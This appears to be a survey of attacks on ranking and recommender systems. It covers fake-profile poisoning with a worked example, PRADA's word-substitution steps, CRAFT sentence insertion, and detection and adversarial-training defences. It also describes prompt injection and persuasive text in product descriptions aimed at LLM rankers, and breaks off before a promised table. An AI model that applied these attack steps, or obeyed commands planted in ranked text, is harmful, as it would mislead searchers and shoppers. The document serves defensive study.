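# Adversarial manipulation of ranking and recommender systems, and defences for ranked outputs

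## How ranked lists are made and where they can be manipulated

A ranking system orders items for a person, such as web pages for a searcher, products for a shopper or films for a subscriber. A search engine orders items by how well they answer a query, while a recommender system usually has no query and orders them by what it has learned about the user's taste. Item owners benefit from a high position, and some try to get one by changing the data the system uses to compute the order. This is called an adversarial attack, and the item whose position the attacker wants to change is called the target. Web spammers have used crude attacks since the early days of the web, and the neural networks that now do much of the ranking have made subtler ones possible.

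### Scores, sorting and the two-stage pipeline

Most rankers use a function f that takes a query q and a document d and returns a relevance score f(q, d), then list the documents from the highest score to the lowest. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences in search, uses this formulation. A document's position depends on all the other scores as well as its own, so a page can fall without any change to its text because somebody else's page has risen. Researchers call f a neural ranking model when it is a neural network.

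Running a large network on every document for every query would take far too long. One version of MS MARCO, a public test collection used in much of this research, has 8.8 million passages, and the web is vastly larger. Engines therefore split the work into stages. In first-stage retrieval, one network turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers), another turns each document into a vector, and the score measures how closely the two vectors match. The document vectors do not depend on the query, so the engine can compute them in advance. This stage cuts millions of documents to a small set of candidates. A re-ranker then produces the final order by reading the query together with each candidate, which is slower but more accurate.

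Some newer systems use a large language model (LLM) in the second stage. The LLM ranker reads several candidates at once and writes out their order. It doesn't have to score each one separately, and words in one candidate can affect how the others are ranked.

An attacker usually has to get past both stages. Liu and colleagues separate retrieval attacks, which bring a document into the candidate set, from ranking attacks, which move a document that is already there, and success at the first stage does not carry over to the second. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents that a search stage has fetched. Planted documents that worked against a plain system mostly failed once a re-ranker was added, even though it was trained only on harmless data. The same paper then gets past the re-ranker with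 documents of the kind it tends to rank highly, which state the answer directly in an authoritative tone, give supporting context and contain nothing irrelevant.

### Matrix factorisation: scores from past behaviour

Recommenders compute their scores from users' past behaviour. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the standard account of how. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and ratings or clicks in the few cells where a user has interacted with an item. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short vector, typically of 20 to 100 numbers. It adjusts those numbers until the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries) roughly reproduces the known cells. The same calculation then fills the empty cells, and the recommender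 sorts each user's unseen items by the result.

Two numbers per vector are enough to show the mechanism. The first number represents action and the second romance, and a user named Vera has the vector (0.9, 0.2).

| Film | Vector | Vera's preference score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| B | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55 |

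Vera's list is A, C, B. For a user with the vector (0.1, 0.8), A, B and C score 0.16, 0.75 and 0.45, so the order reverses to B, C, A. A real system learns its dimensions in training. Nobody labels them, and many have no plain meaning.

False data affects the model during training. Koren and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through the known ratings one at a time. For each rating, it computes the error e, the true rating minus the predicted one, and adds γ(e·p − λq) to the item's vector q, where p is the user's vector, γ is a small step size and λ is a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing. A rating above the prediction moves the item's vector towards the vector of the user who gave it.

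Suppose an attacker wants film B to rank above film C on Vera's list. The attacker opens two accounts and rates other films so that each account has the vector (1, 0), that of a pure action fan. Each account then rates B at 1. With γ at 0.1, no penalty, and the accounts' vectors held fixed, the predicted value of the first rating is 0.3, so the error is 0.7 and B moves to (0.37, 0.9). The second rating moves B to (0.433, 0.9). Vera's score for B is now 0.57, just above the 0.55 for C, although neither Vera's vector nor C's has changed. Honest ratings would pull B back, and a popular film has thousands of them, so the number of false accounts an attack needs has to be found by experiment.

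Matrix factorization is an old method, but Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), several of them at Netflix, call it widely used in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?* and note that carefully tuned versions still match or beat neural models on some benchmarks. Current versions mostly learn from clicks and purchases instead of star ratings. For example, the base model in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) represents each user and each item with 20 numbers, and learns to score the items a user interacted with above a sample of those the user did not. Other recommenders train on pairs of items, learning to score the chosen item above the unchosen one.

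### Where an attacker can get in

The most direct way to manipulate a ranking is to change the item being ranked. Sellers write their own product descriptions and site owners write their own pages, so either can add words to raise their rank. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes the usual attack on neural ranking models, in which the attacker inserts a short, fluent passage into a document with commercial, political or false content. The passage raises the document's score without giving readers what they searched for. Images can be altered for the same purpose if the system uses them to compute scores.

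Recommenders that learn from behaviour can also be manipulated through fake profiles, which are accounts with invented ratings, clicks or purchases. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two motives in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*. Vendors typically want to promote their own item or demote a rival's, while a competing platform may want to make recommendations worse for everyone. Both kinds of attacker are constrained because accounts cost money, odd behaviour attracts attention, and outsiders know little about the system.

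Attackers can also manipulate the query, though this is less obvious because the query comes from the user. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, studied shops where customers search with a photograph. An attacker can publish product pictures on web pages with faint, calculated changes to their pixels. A shopper who searches with one of these pictures gets results in the order the attacker chose, even though the shop's catalogue is unchanged.

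These routes differ in when they take effect. Edits to a document or a query act when the system computes the list, and the model's weights stay as they were. Liu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the change p to document d that makes

K − rank(q, d + p) + λ · similarity(d, d + p)

as large as possible. The first part rewards a position near the top. The second rewards a text that still resembles the original, so that readers and spam filters notice nothing, and λ sets the balance between the two.

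Fake profiles act earlier, through the training data. Adding false data to a recommender's training set to change what it learns is called poisoning. Wang and colleagues write it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the recommender on real and false data together, and the outer problem is to choose false data that makes the trained recommender produce the lists the attacker wants. Testing each new set of profiles therefore means training a model again, and an attacker without access to the real one trains a stand-in. Where training runs on users' own devices, an attacker can also send false updates directly to the shared model, which Wang and colleagues call model poisoning. Search researchers instead use "corpus poisoning" to mean planting documents in the collection that an engine searches, which involves no training.

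How much an attacker can see of a ranking system matters as much as what they can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each part of the input to raise the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Zhou and colleagues note that such an attacker may have no access to gradients or scores, see only the top of the list, and be able to send only a limited number of queries before the service treats them as an attack. Liu and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which the attacker sends many queries, trains a surrogate model to imitate the returned lists, and attacks the surrogate in the hope that the same edits work on the original. Ranked lists are useful for this training because each one contains many comparisons between items. White-box results therefore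 show a model's weaknesses, but only black-box results are direct evidence of how an outsider could exploit them.

### Measuring a change in a list

Attacks also differ in whether they target absolute rank or relative order. An item's absolute rank is its position in the whole list, while relative order is the order of a chosen set of items among themselves. If products A and B move from places 1 and 2 to places 31 and 32, their absolute ranks change but their relative order does not. Swapping them at the top would reverse their relative order, though each would move only one place. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier attacks had all targeted absolute rank.

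Most benchmark studies of search also report absolute rank. Liu and colleagues list the usual measures: the share of targets that rise, the average number of places they gain, and the share that reach the top K, the first K positions, which are usually all that a user sees. A document that climbs from 900th to 850th counts as a success on the first measure, even though hardly anybody will see it.

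Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how closely two lists agree in order. It is the share of item pairs that both lists order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so it runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for a full reversal. For example, swapping B and D in the list A, B, C, D, E gives A, D, C, B, E. Of the ten pairs, three have reversed (B and C, B and D, C and D) and seven have not, so tau is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Two of the three reversed pairs involve C, even though C stayed in third place.

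In a five-item list, swapping two neighbours gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8, whether they are first and second or fourth and fifth. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) counts this as a fault wherever the top of the list matters most, and favours rank-biased overlap, which measures the share of items common to both lists at each depth and gives shallow depths more weight. The fault matters when studying attacks, because an attacker can make money from a swap at the top but not from one at the bottom.

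Measures of membership have the opposite blind spot. Overlap between two top-K lists, as *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) points out, takes no account of the order above the cutoff or below it. Let K be 3 and compare two attacks on the same five items:

| List | Order | Share of the top 3 kept | Tau against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C, D, E | – | – |
| First attack | C, B, A, D, E | 3 of 3 | 0.4 |
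| Second attack | A, B, D, C, E | 2 of 3 | 0.8 |

The first attack moved the leader down to third place, which does not affect a membership measure because the list still contains the same items. The second attack removed C from the displayed list, but it is the milder of the two when measured by tau.

The first case can arise easily. Suppose the five items score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.55, and the attacker can shift any score by at most 0.05. The attacker can then put A, B and C in any order, but cannot come close to moving D into the top three. A certificate is a proof that no manipulation within a stated limit can change a stated property. In this example, a certificate could cover which items are in the top three, but not their order.

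Ordinary quality measures miss some of this damage too. Liu and colleagues call a ranker robust if an attack changes its score on a chosen measure over the top K by no more than a set threshold. Reordering items within the top K doesn't change recall, the share of relevant items that made the list, so a ranker judged on recall would still count as robust. Measures that give more weight to higher places do change, unless the items that swap places are equally relevant. If two equally good office chairs trade first and third place, the searcher is no worse off, but the seller of the chair that dropped to third is.

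### What a position is worth

*Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed the search log of a mid-size online retailer. In searches that led to exactly one click, the first product got the click 16.5% of the time and the tenth 4.0%. Part of that difference must come from how well the products matched the search, since a shop tries to put better matches higher. But when two products with nearly identical pictures appeared in the same search and one of them got the click, the higher-placed product got it in 63.9% of cases, while the better match for the query got it in only 55.8%. This is still an association, because the shop chose the order using information missing from the public data.

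Random orderings give firmer evidence. The travel site Expedia has shown some visitors hotels in random order, and *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses those searches to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. Visitors still paid less attention to hotels further down the list, and clicking on one hotel made them much less likely to click on another, so hotels seen early took clicks before later ones could compete for them. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) cites an earlier experiment on the same site in which the ranking changed which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it. A high position attracts attention but does not seem to persuade people to buy, so a manipulator with a poor product should expect to gain less from it than the click figures suggest.

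The value of the top place in web search is changing. *AI Overviews in Germany*, by SISTRIX, a firm that sells search data, reports that people click the first Google result in over 27% of searches on average, but in 11% of searches where Google shows an AI Overview, its machine-written summary of the results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked on results in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a source it cited. Someone who depends on visits for income therefore has less to gain on these pages, but someone who wants the summary to repeat a claim doesn't need clicks.

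### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study manipulation in several ways that measure different things. In a benchmark attack, they edit documents in a fixed collection and measure how far the edits move them in the ranking. This shows how vulnerable one ranker is to an attacker with a stated level of access, assuming that no other author changes their documents. In simulations with fake users, researchers add invented profiles to a public set of ratings, retrain the recommender and examine the lists that honest users would get. These simulations can show how many profiles an attack needs if the platform filters none of them out. Training experiments compare a recommender with and without a defence such as adversarial training, in which the model learns on worst-case perturbations. They can show how much the defence helps against the attacks tested.

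Only a proof covers attacks nobody has tried, and it holds only up to its stated limit and for the ranker it describes. In competitions, authors rewrite their documents over many rounds to rank higher, so researchers don't have to assume that everyone else's documents stay fixed and can study where a contest settles and how it affects the quality of the texts. To learn whether anyone manipulates real systems and benefits from it, researchers have to observe search engines and online shops in use, but they seldom know the ranking formula and almost never see what the list would have been without the manipulation.

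## Benchmark experiments: edited documents against neural search rankers

In a benchmark attack, only the target document changes, so any change in the ranking comes from the edit. Most of these experiments use MS MARCO, whose passages average 58 words. Many of the rankers are built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers train further to score how well a text answers a query.

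### How a small edit lifts a document

A neural ranker first turns each word into a vector. Words with nearly the same meaning have similar but not identical vectors, so swapping "useful" for "helpful" slightly changes the relevance score even though a reader sees no difference. The attacker looks for swaps that raise the score.

The word substitution attack puts this search within a limit. Let d be a document of M words and ε a number between 0 and 1. The attacker may replace at most ε·M words, each with a synonym, so the permitted edits form the set

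B(d, ε) = { d′ : (number of words in which d′ differs from d) / M ≤ ε }.

The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a d′ in this set that has the same meaning as d and a higher score, f(q, d′) > f(q, d). *RobustMask* (2025), discussed later with the proofs, states the limit as a number of words R instead of a share. Even a tight limit leaves too many possible edits to try them all. If every word in a 58-word passage has four synonyms and the attacker may change five words, there are more than 4.6 billion possibilities.

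Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, named the attack and gave a black-box method for it. Their attacker sees only the positions of the returned documents, without scores or weights, and works in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate. The attacker sends the ranker many queries, labels the top result for each as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, and trains a separate copy of BERT on these labels.
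2. Find the words that matter. The surrogate's gradient shows which words in the target most affect its place among its rivals. The attacker keeps the top 50 in a long document or the top 20 in a passage.
3. Work out which way to move them. The attacker shifts the vectors of these words in the direction that most improves the target's place. The shifted vectors seldom belong to real words.
4. Choose synonyms and test them. For each word, the attacker takes the synonym whose vector lies closest to the shifted one, puts it in the document and checks the new rank on the real ranker. If the rank has improved, the synonym stays. Otherwise the old word goes back.

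The second and third steps need a quantity with a gradient, and a position in a list has none. Wu and colleagues therefore use a loss that adds up, over all rival documents d′,

max(0, β − s(target) + s(d′)),

where s is the surrogate's score and β is a margin, usually 1. A rival adds nothing once the target beats it by the full margin. For example, if the target scores 2.0 and its two rivals score 3.5 and 1.5, the loss is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0. An edit that raises the target to 2.4 cuts the loss to 2.2, although the order of the three documents has not changed yet.

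Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On long documents, the full attack raised the rank of 96.7% of targets. Picking words at random instead of by gradient raised 86.1%, and shifting the vectors in random directions raised 94.7%. But when they dropped the fourth step and used the nearest words to the shifted vectors, success fell to 39.6%. Most of the attack's success seems to come from trying synonyms on the real ranker and keeping those that work, which takes up to 50 trials per document.

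In one example, a page about Japan's system of government rose from 60th to 35th for the query "government does do". The edits included changing "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", but one introduced an error by changing "it awards the vote" to "he awards the vote". Three annotators read a mixture of original and edited documents and judged 88% of the originals and 85% of the edited ones to be unedited. They were less sure that the edits preserved the meaning, rating them 1.37 on average on a scale where 1 means partial agreement with the original and 2 means full agreement.

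### What counts as success

The 96.7% figure is the share of targets that rose by at least one place, which can mean little. In Wu and colleagues' own comparisons, replacing the first 50 words of long documents with random words raised 65.9% of the targets. Doing the same to short passages, with 20 random words, raised only 9.3%, so the measure is much easier to satisfy on some datasets than on others.

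*Led to Mislead* reran PRADA against a different BERT-style ranker, on MS MARCO passages that started between 51st and 100th place. PRADA raised 59.8% of them and brought 1.2% into the top ten. The average rise across all targets was 13.4 places. None of the passages that started in the last five places of a list of 1,000 reached the top ten. PRADA showed that an outsider could move documents by changing a few words, but it rarely moves them high enough for a searcher to see them.

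In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) test the smallest attack so far, which changes a single word per document. They average the vectors of the words in the query and take the vocabulary word closest to that average, which they call the query centre. They then place it in the target document in one of three ways. The simplest puts it at the beginning, because earlier work had found BERT rankers especially sensitive there. The second replaces the most similar word in the document with it. The strongest uses the ranker's gradient to pick 20 promising positions, tries the word in each and keeps the version with the highest score.

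They tested this on two rankers, one built on BERT and the other, monoT5, built on Google's T5 language model. The queries, 43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020, came from the Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search. Success again means any rise in rank.

| Attack | BERT, 2019 / 2020 | monoT5, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Query centre at the beginning | 56.6% / 44.2% | 57.5% / 50.2% |
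| Query centre replaces a similar word | 38.1% / 30.9% | 53.8% / 45.5% |
| Query centre placed by gradient | 91.0% / 87.1% | 65.2% / 59.5% |
| PRADA with access to the weights | 96.7% / 97.7% | 69.8% / 59.6% |

The gradient version on BERT produced the paper's headline result of up to 91% success, with fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) changed per document on average. This is a white-box attack, so an outsider could not run it as described. The two versions that need no access to the ranker succeeded in 31% to 57% of cases. Karmakar and colleagues report no trial with a random word, so it is unclear how many of these rises any change to the text would have produced. But the average gain was positive in every case, from about 2 to 9 places, so the query centre does seem to push documents upwards.

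Documents ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that documents near the top already score about as high as they can, while those at the bottom are too far from the query for one word to help. With the 2019 queries, the gradient version raised documents by an average of 13 places on BERT. That would move a document from 60th to 47th, which is still far below what most searchers look at but could matter in an engine that passes only the top 50 to a further stage.

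### Inserting text instead of swapping words

An attacker who adds text has more freedom than one who replaces words with synonyms, which must keep the original meaning. A new sentence can introduce the subject of the query, and adding it leaves the attacker's original message intact.

Early attacks inserted triggers, short strings of tokens chosen to raise the score. PAT puts one at the start of the document and is designed to keep it fluent, while Brittle-BERT gives less weight to fluency. Later methods write whole sentences. IDEM has a language model produce up to 500 sentences that connect the query to the document, then picks the one that best combines a higher score with a natural fit. EMPRA takes the vector of a sentence in the document, moves it step by step towards the query and turns the result back into text. AttChain has a large language model rewrite longer stretches of the document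 in five rounds, using higher-ranked documents as examples and testing each version on the ranker.

*Led to Mislead* compares all of these with its own method, CRAFT, which trains a language model specifically to write such sentences. To build the training data, another model reads the top five documents for a query and proposes sentences for the target. The ranker tests each sentence at different places in the document, and the model revises the failures for up to five rounds. CRAFT's language model first learns to imitate the sentences that produced large gains. It then trains on pairs of sentences, learning to prefer one that moved the document into the top ten over one that narrowly failed to.

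The table gives results on MS MARCO. The first three columns of figures are for targets initially ranked 51st to 100th, and the last is for those initially ranked 996th to 1,000th.

| Method | What it changes | Any rise | Reached top 50 | Reached top 10 | Reached top 10 from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Words, for synonyms | 59.8% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PAT | Trigger at the start | 46.8% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
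| Brittle-BERT | Trigger at the start | 76.3% | 56.8% | 12.9% | 4.2% |
| IDEM | One added sentence | 97.3% | 84.8% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| AttChain | Rewritten passages | 92.1% | 83.9% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| EMPRA | Added sentences | 99.4% | 93.4% | 43.5% | 10.7% |
| CRAFT | One added sentence | 99.4% | 95.8% | 44.5% | 22.2% |

EMPRA and CRAFT raised similar shares of documents, but CRAFT moved documents from the bottom of the list into the top ten twice as often. Inserting text worked better than swapping words, and the size of the edit doesn't explain the gap. IDEM, which inserts text, changed an average of 11.6 tokens per document, fewer than the 13.1 changed by PRADA, which swaps words, yet IDEM's documents reached the top ten about 27 times as often.

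CRAFT's training sentences must not answer or repeat the query, but each must contain at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked documents. This makes CRAFT a fluent form of keyword stuffing, which also works on neural rankers. In Wu and colleagues' tests, repeating the query raised the rank of 93.1% of documents and 99.5% of passages. A ranker is partly right to promote a passage that gains a sentence on the right subject, but the fault is in how far the passage moves. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", one CRAFT sentence moved a passage about the tax status of clergy from 72nd place to 4th.

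An attacker doesn't necessarily need the exact ranker either. CRAFT's sentences, developed against one model, brought 43.1% of the same kind of mid-list targets into the top ten on each of two other BERT-style rankers, 27.6% on a ranker that compares vectors, and 19.0% on an LLM ranker, though LLM rankers have weaknesses of their own. *Led to Mislead* produces a finished document by ranking several versions and keeping the best, so the attacker needs at least a similar ranker to test on, even though the paper says the trained writer needs no further access to the ranker it attacks.

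All of these attacks target one query, but people reach a real page through many. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a topic-oriented attack, which looks for one edit that raises a document's rank for a group of queries on the same subject. It also reports that inserting words such as "true" into documents works against monoT5 and similar models whatever the query. Other attackers plant new documents instead of editing old ones. *Led to Mislead* describes work that sorts queries into clusters and builds passages whose vectors match a cluster, so that a few passages can mislead first-stage retrieval on many queries. A follow-up found that such passages transfer poorly to other retrieval models. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) also adds new documents, written by a language model, to the candidates.

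### Detecting edited documents

A search engine could try to remove edited documents before ranking. To test this, Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, paired about 164,000 documents edited by PRADA, PAT and IDEM with their originals. They tried four kinds of detector. The first is a spam score, which looks for overused terms. The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and tends to be high for clumsy writing. The third is an acceptability model, which scores grammar. The fourth is a classifier, either BERT or its relative RoBERTa, trained on original and edited documents.

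They first tested the detectors on equal numbers of original and edited documents, so that guessing would be right half the time. They then ran the detectors in a search engine, where each query had up to 1,000 candidates, at most three of which were edited. For this test they measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the top ten, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and nothing if it is below tenth.

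| Detector | Accuracy on equal numbers | MRR after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | – | 0.392 |
| Attack, no filter | – | 0.360 |
| Spam score | 59% | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 61% | 0.273 |
| Acceptability | 73% | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, reads the document only | 98% | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, reads query and document | 99% | 0.345 |

The three simple filters did more harm than the attack because they removed relevant documents. The spam filter removed 0.74 relevant documents per query, and most queries in this collection have only one relevant document. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the filters to give the best possible ranking, the filters removed almost nothing.

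The classifier that took the query as input had the highest accuracy but made the ranking worse. Edited documents are built to look relevant, so this classifier partly learned to treat relevance as evidence of editing. The version given only the document recovered most of the lost ranking quality, but it wrongly flagged 1.6% of original documents, or about 16 of every 1,000 candidates, to catch at most three edited ones.

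The classifiers also worked well only on attacks they had been trained on. RoBERTa trained only on PRADA's edits, without the query, detected 99.8% of new PRADA edits but 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. The acceptability model, which was not trained on any attack, was more consistent across methods, with about 80% accuracy on PRADA and PAT but only 59% on IDEM's more fluent sentences.

More fluent attack text has since weakened detectors of this kind further. In the *Led to Mislead* tests, original passages had an average perplexity of 45.1. PRADA raised it to 118.4, but documents with CRAFT's sentences averaged 42.5, making them slightly more fluent than the originals by this measure. They also matched the originals' acceptability score of 0.8, and a spam detector flagged them about as often as untouched text. *Led to Mislead* did not test a classifier trained on CRAFT's own sentences.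 Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier might work well until the attacker switched to a different text generator.

### Training the ranker to resist edits

Developers can train a ranker to react less to edits instead of filtering documents. The simplest method is data augmentation, in which the developer adds copies of every training document with randomly chosen synonyms, so that the ranker learns to score them similarly. In adversarial training, the developer instead runs an attack on the training documents and adds the harmfully edited versions to the training data. Both methods usually make a ranker somewhat worse on ordinary queries.

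Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT) is meant to avoid that drawback. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits a ranker's errors under attack into two types: documents it ranks wrongly even when nobody has edited them, and documents it ranks correctly but that a permitted edit could move. The paper proves that the share of documents in the second group is no larger than the share of all documents whose position some permitted edit can change. Training a ranker to keep its order under attack therefore lowers the upper bound on the second type of error, and this training doesn't need labels for the correct order.

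The loss has a term for each part:

L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv.

L_nat is the ordinary training loss, which rewards the ranker for scoring the relevant document above irrelevant ones. L_adv compares the ranker's own output before and after an attack, and λ, set at 0.5 in the main experiments, balances the two. One version of L_adv turns the scores in each list into probabilities and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Liu and colleagues worried that this penalises too lightly the case that matters most, in which one document jumps from the bottom to the top and all the others slip by just one place. Their other versions work on the order itself. The one called ListMLE is

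L_adv = −log P(order of the clean list | scores of the attacked list).

The probability comes from drawing documents one at a time. Each remaining document's chance of being drawn next is proportional to its weight, which rises with its score. Suppose A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1. The chance of drawing them in the order A, B, C is 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. If an edit to C raises its weight to 9, the chance falls to 6/18 × 3/12 = 0.083 and the loss rises to 2.48. Training then adjusts the ranker to reduce the effect of the edit.

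Liu and colleagues generated training examples by using PRADA's method to attack ten documents for each of 100,000 queries. They then tested the rankers on 1,000 other queries, with nine edited documents in each list. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Training | MRR, clean | MRR, attacked | Edited documents that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Data augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
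| Adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE version | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

PIAT did slightly better on clean queries than standard training, while the other two methods did slightly worse. CertDR, a defence that comes with a proof, had a clean MRR of only 0.320. PIAT's advantage depends on λ, because giving the adversarial term too much weight noticeably hurt clean results. With a version of L_adv based on ListNet, an older method, the share of edited documents that moved up the ranking fell to 36.1%, the lowest for BERT. More than a third of the edits therefore still worked against the best training, even though the training data contained the same kind of attack.

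Liu and colleagues tested PIAT only on word substitution and list other attacks as future work. In the *Led to Mislead* comparison, word substitution was the method least likely to bring a document into the top ten. It is unknown whether PIAT's training would also help against inserted sentences. It may not, since Chen and colleagues' classifiers failed on unfamiliar attacks.

### From a benchmark to a working search engine

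Most of these experiments test only the re-ranker, on a ready-made list of candidates. Chen and colleagues say they did this for simplicity. In a working engine, the edited document would also have to get through first-stage retrieval, and word substitution might prevent that. The candidates in these tests often come from BM25, a formula that gives documents higher scores for containing the words of the query, so replacing one of those words with a synonym could drop the document from the list.

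Testing edits is also much easier on a benchmark. PRADA checks the rank after every swap, which takes a fraction of a second on a laboratory ranker. On the web, the site owner would have to publish each version and wait for the engine to index it, while other pages changed and the engine updated its models. *Led to Mislead* criticises AttChain for assuming unlimited access to the ranker. An attacker can test edits on a substitute ranker instead, and CRAFT's results on other rankers suggest that this would work to some extent, but those rankers were all research models scoring the same text.

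Working search engines use more than text to rank pages. Wu and colleagues point out that web spammers have long built networks of links to make their pages look important, which suggests that links also affect ranking. The benchmark rankers use only the query and the document, so an edit that moves a page 60 places there might move it much less where links count too. Human review is another obstacle to attackers, and the experiments barely test it. The annotators judged isolated documents, and the experiments included no user complaints about bad results and no check of what else the same site had published. Wu and colleagues left an attack on a real search engine to future work.

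For these reasons, the success rates are poor predictions of what a site owner could achieve. They are better evidence for comparing methods, because the experiments test every method with the same ranker, queries and starting positions. The failed defences are also informative, because the simple filters damaged the ranking even on a tidy collection of short passages, and even after Chen and colleagues had tuned them on examples of the attacks being tested. An engine searching the whole web would not have such examples.

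## Benchmark experiments: product and web text written to sway language models that rank

Sellers and site owners have also begun to write for LLM rankers. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing one's own content so that an LLM-based search engine or shop shows it more prominently. GEO includes both ordinary marketing and fraud, which can use the same techniques.

### How one text can affect the whole list

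Suppose a ranker scores four products separately and gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The seller of D can edit its description until D outranks the other three, but A will still rank above B and B above C, because the edit changes only D's score. An LLM ranker that receives all four descriptions in one prompt produces the order from the whole text, so a sentence in D's description can also change whether A ranks above B.

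In one example from *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write a first-person review for one listing in a search for a car-engine hose. The review described trying several hoses and named the rivals that had supposedly failed. The listing rose from tenth place to first. Studies of LLM rankers usually record only the target's final position, so it is unclear how much such text also reorders the rivals among themselves.

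*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four formats of LLM ranker, which differ in how many documents the model reads at once. A pointwise ranker scores one document at a time. A pairwise ranker picks the better of two documents, and the system builds the list from many such comparisons. A setwise ranker repeatedly picks the best document from a small set, and a listwise ranker reads all the candidates and writes out their order. In all but the pointwise format, a candidate's text can affect how the model treats the others. The order of the candidates in the prompt also affects the ranking, so a target can gain or lose places without any edit.

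### Strings, instructions and arguments

Optimised strings are sequences of tokens that a program builds to raise the target's rank. The program appends a suffix to the target's description and uses the ranker's gradient to find promising replacements for each token in the suffix. It tests these replacements, keeps the best and repeats this hundreds of times. The result is often gibberish, so some newer methods penalise text that reads badly.

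An attacker can also put a command to the model in a product description, which is called prompt injection. An LLM ranker receives the platform's instructions and the sellers' descriptions as one stretch of text, so it may follow a seller's command. The command can replace the task by telling the model to choose the seller's document, or it can redefine what counts as relevant so that the document fits.

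Persuasive rewriting gives the model reasons to prefer the item. The seller, usually with another LLM's help, adds true or invented statistics, quotations, citations, testimonials or comparisons with rivals. The three approaches can overlap. One optimised suffix in the experiments described next was mostly garbled but ended in an instruction to the ranker.

### Fifteen methods on the same lists

Until recently, researchers tested each new method on products they chose themselves, with their own prompt and ranker, so nobody could tell which methods were stronger. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 methods under the same conditions. They took 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, from five datasets and used every item once as the target, giving 729 targets. For each target, they ran the ranker on ten random orders of the list, before and after the edit to the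 target's text, and took the target's median position.

The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The edited texts were then tested on three other LLM rankers: Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. All four are small models from 2024. A cross-encoder was also used for comparison. Like the BERT rankers in earlier experiments, it reads the query with one item at a time.

Their main measure is the normalised rank gain. If the target's median position is r_b before the edit and r_a after it, in a list of L items, the gain is

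(r_b − r_a) / (L − 1).

A move from last place to first gives 1, no movement gives 0, and a fall gives a negative number. For example, a product that rises from 8th to 3.5th in a list of ten gains (8 − 3.5) / 9 = 0.5. A half place can occur when the median of ten positions falls between two of them.

The 15 methods differ in what the attacker needs. Three of them (STS, RAF and StealthRank) use the ranker's weights to optimise a suffix. Ten are rewriting styles that an LLM applies without access to the ranker. Most of these styles come from the first work on GEO. C-SEO Bench, an earlier benchmark, also tested what happens when several sellers use them at once.

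The last two methods have an LLM write a persuasive suffix. Zero-Shot generates one suffix and uses it unchanged. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) searches for a better one by querying the ranker. It starts with three suffixes and tests each with the list in two random orders. In each of up to five rounds, it keeps the best five suffixes and has the LLM write three new versions of each.

The table lists the three weight-based methods, the two suffix-writing methods and the six strongest rewriting styles. The other four styles gained at most 0.03 on any of the LLM rankers.

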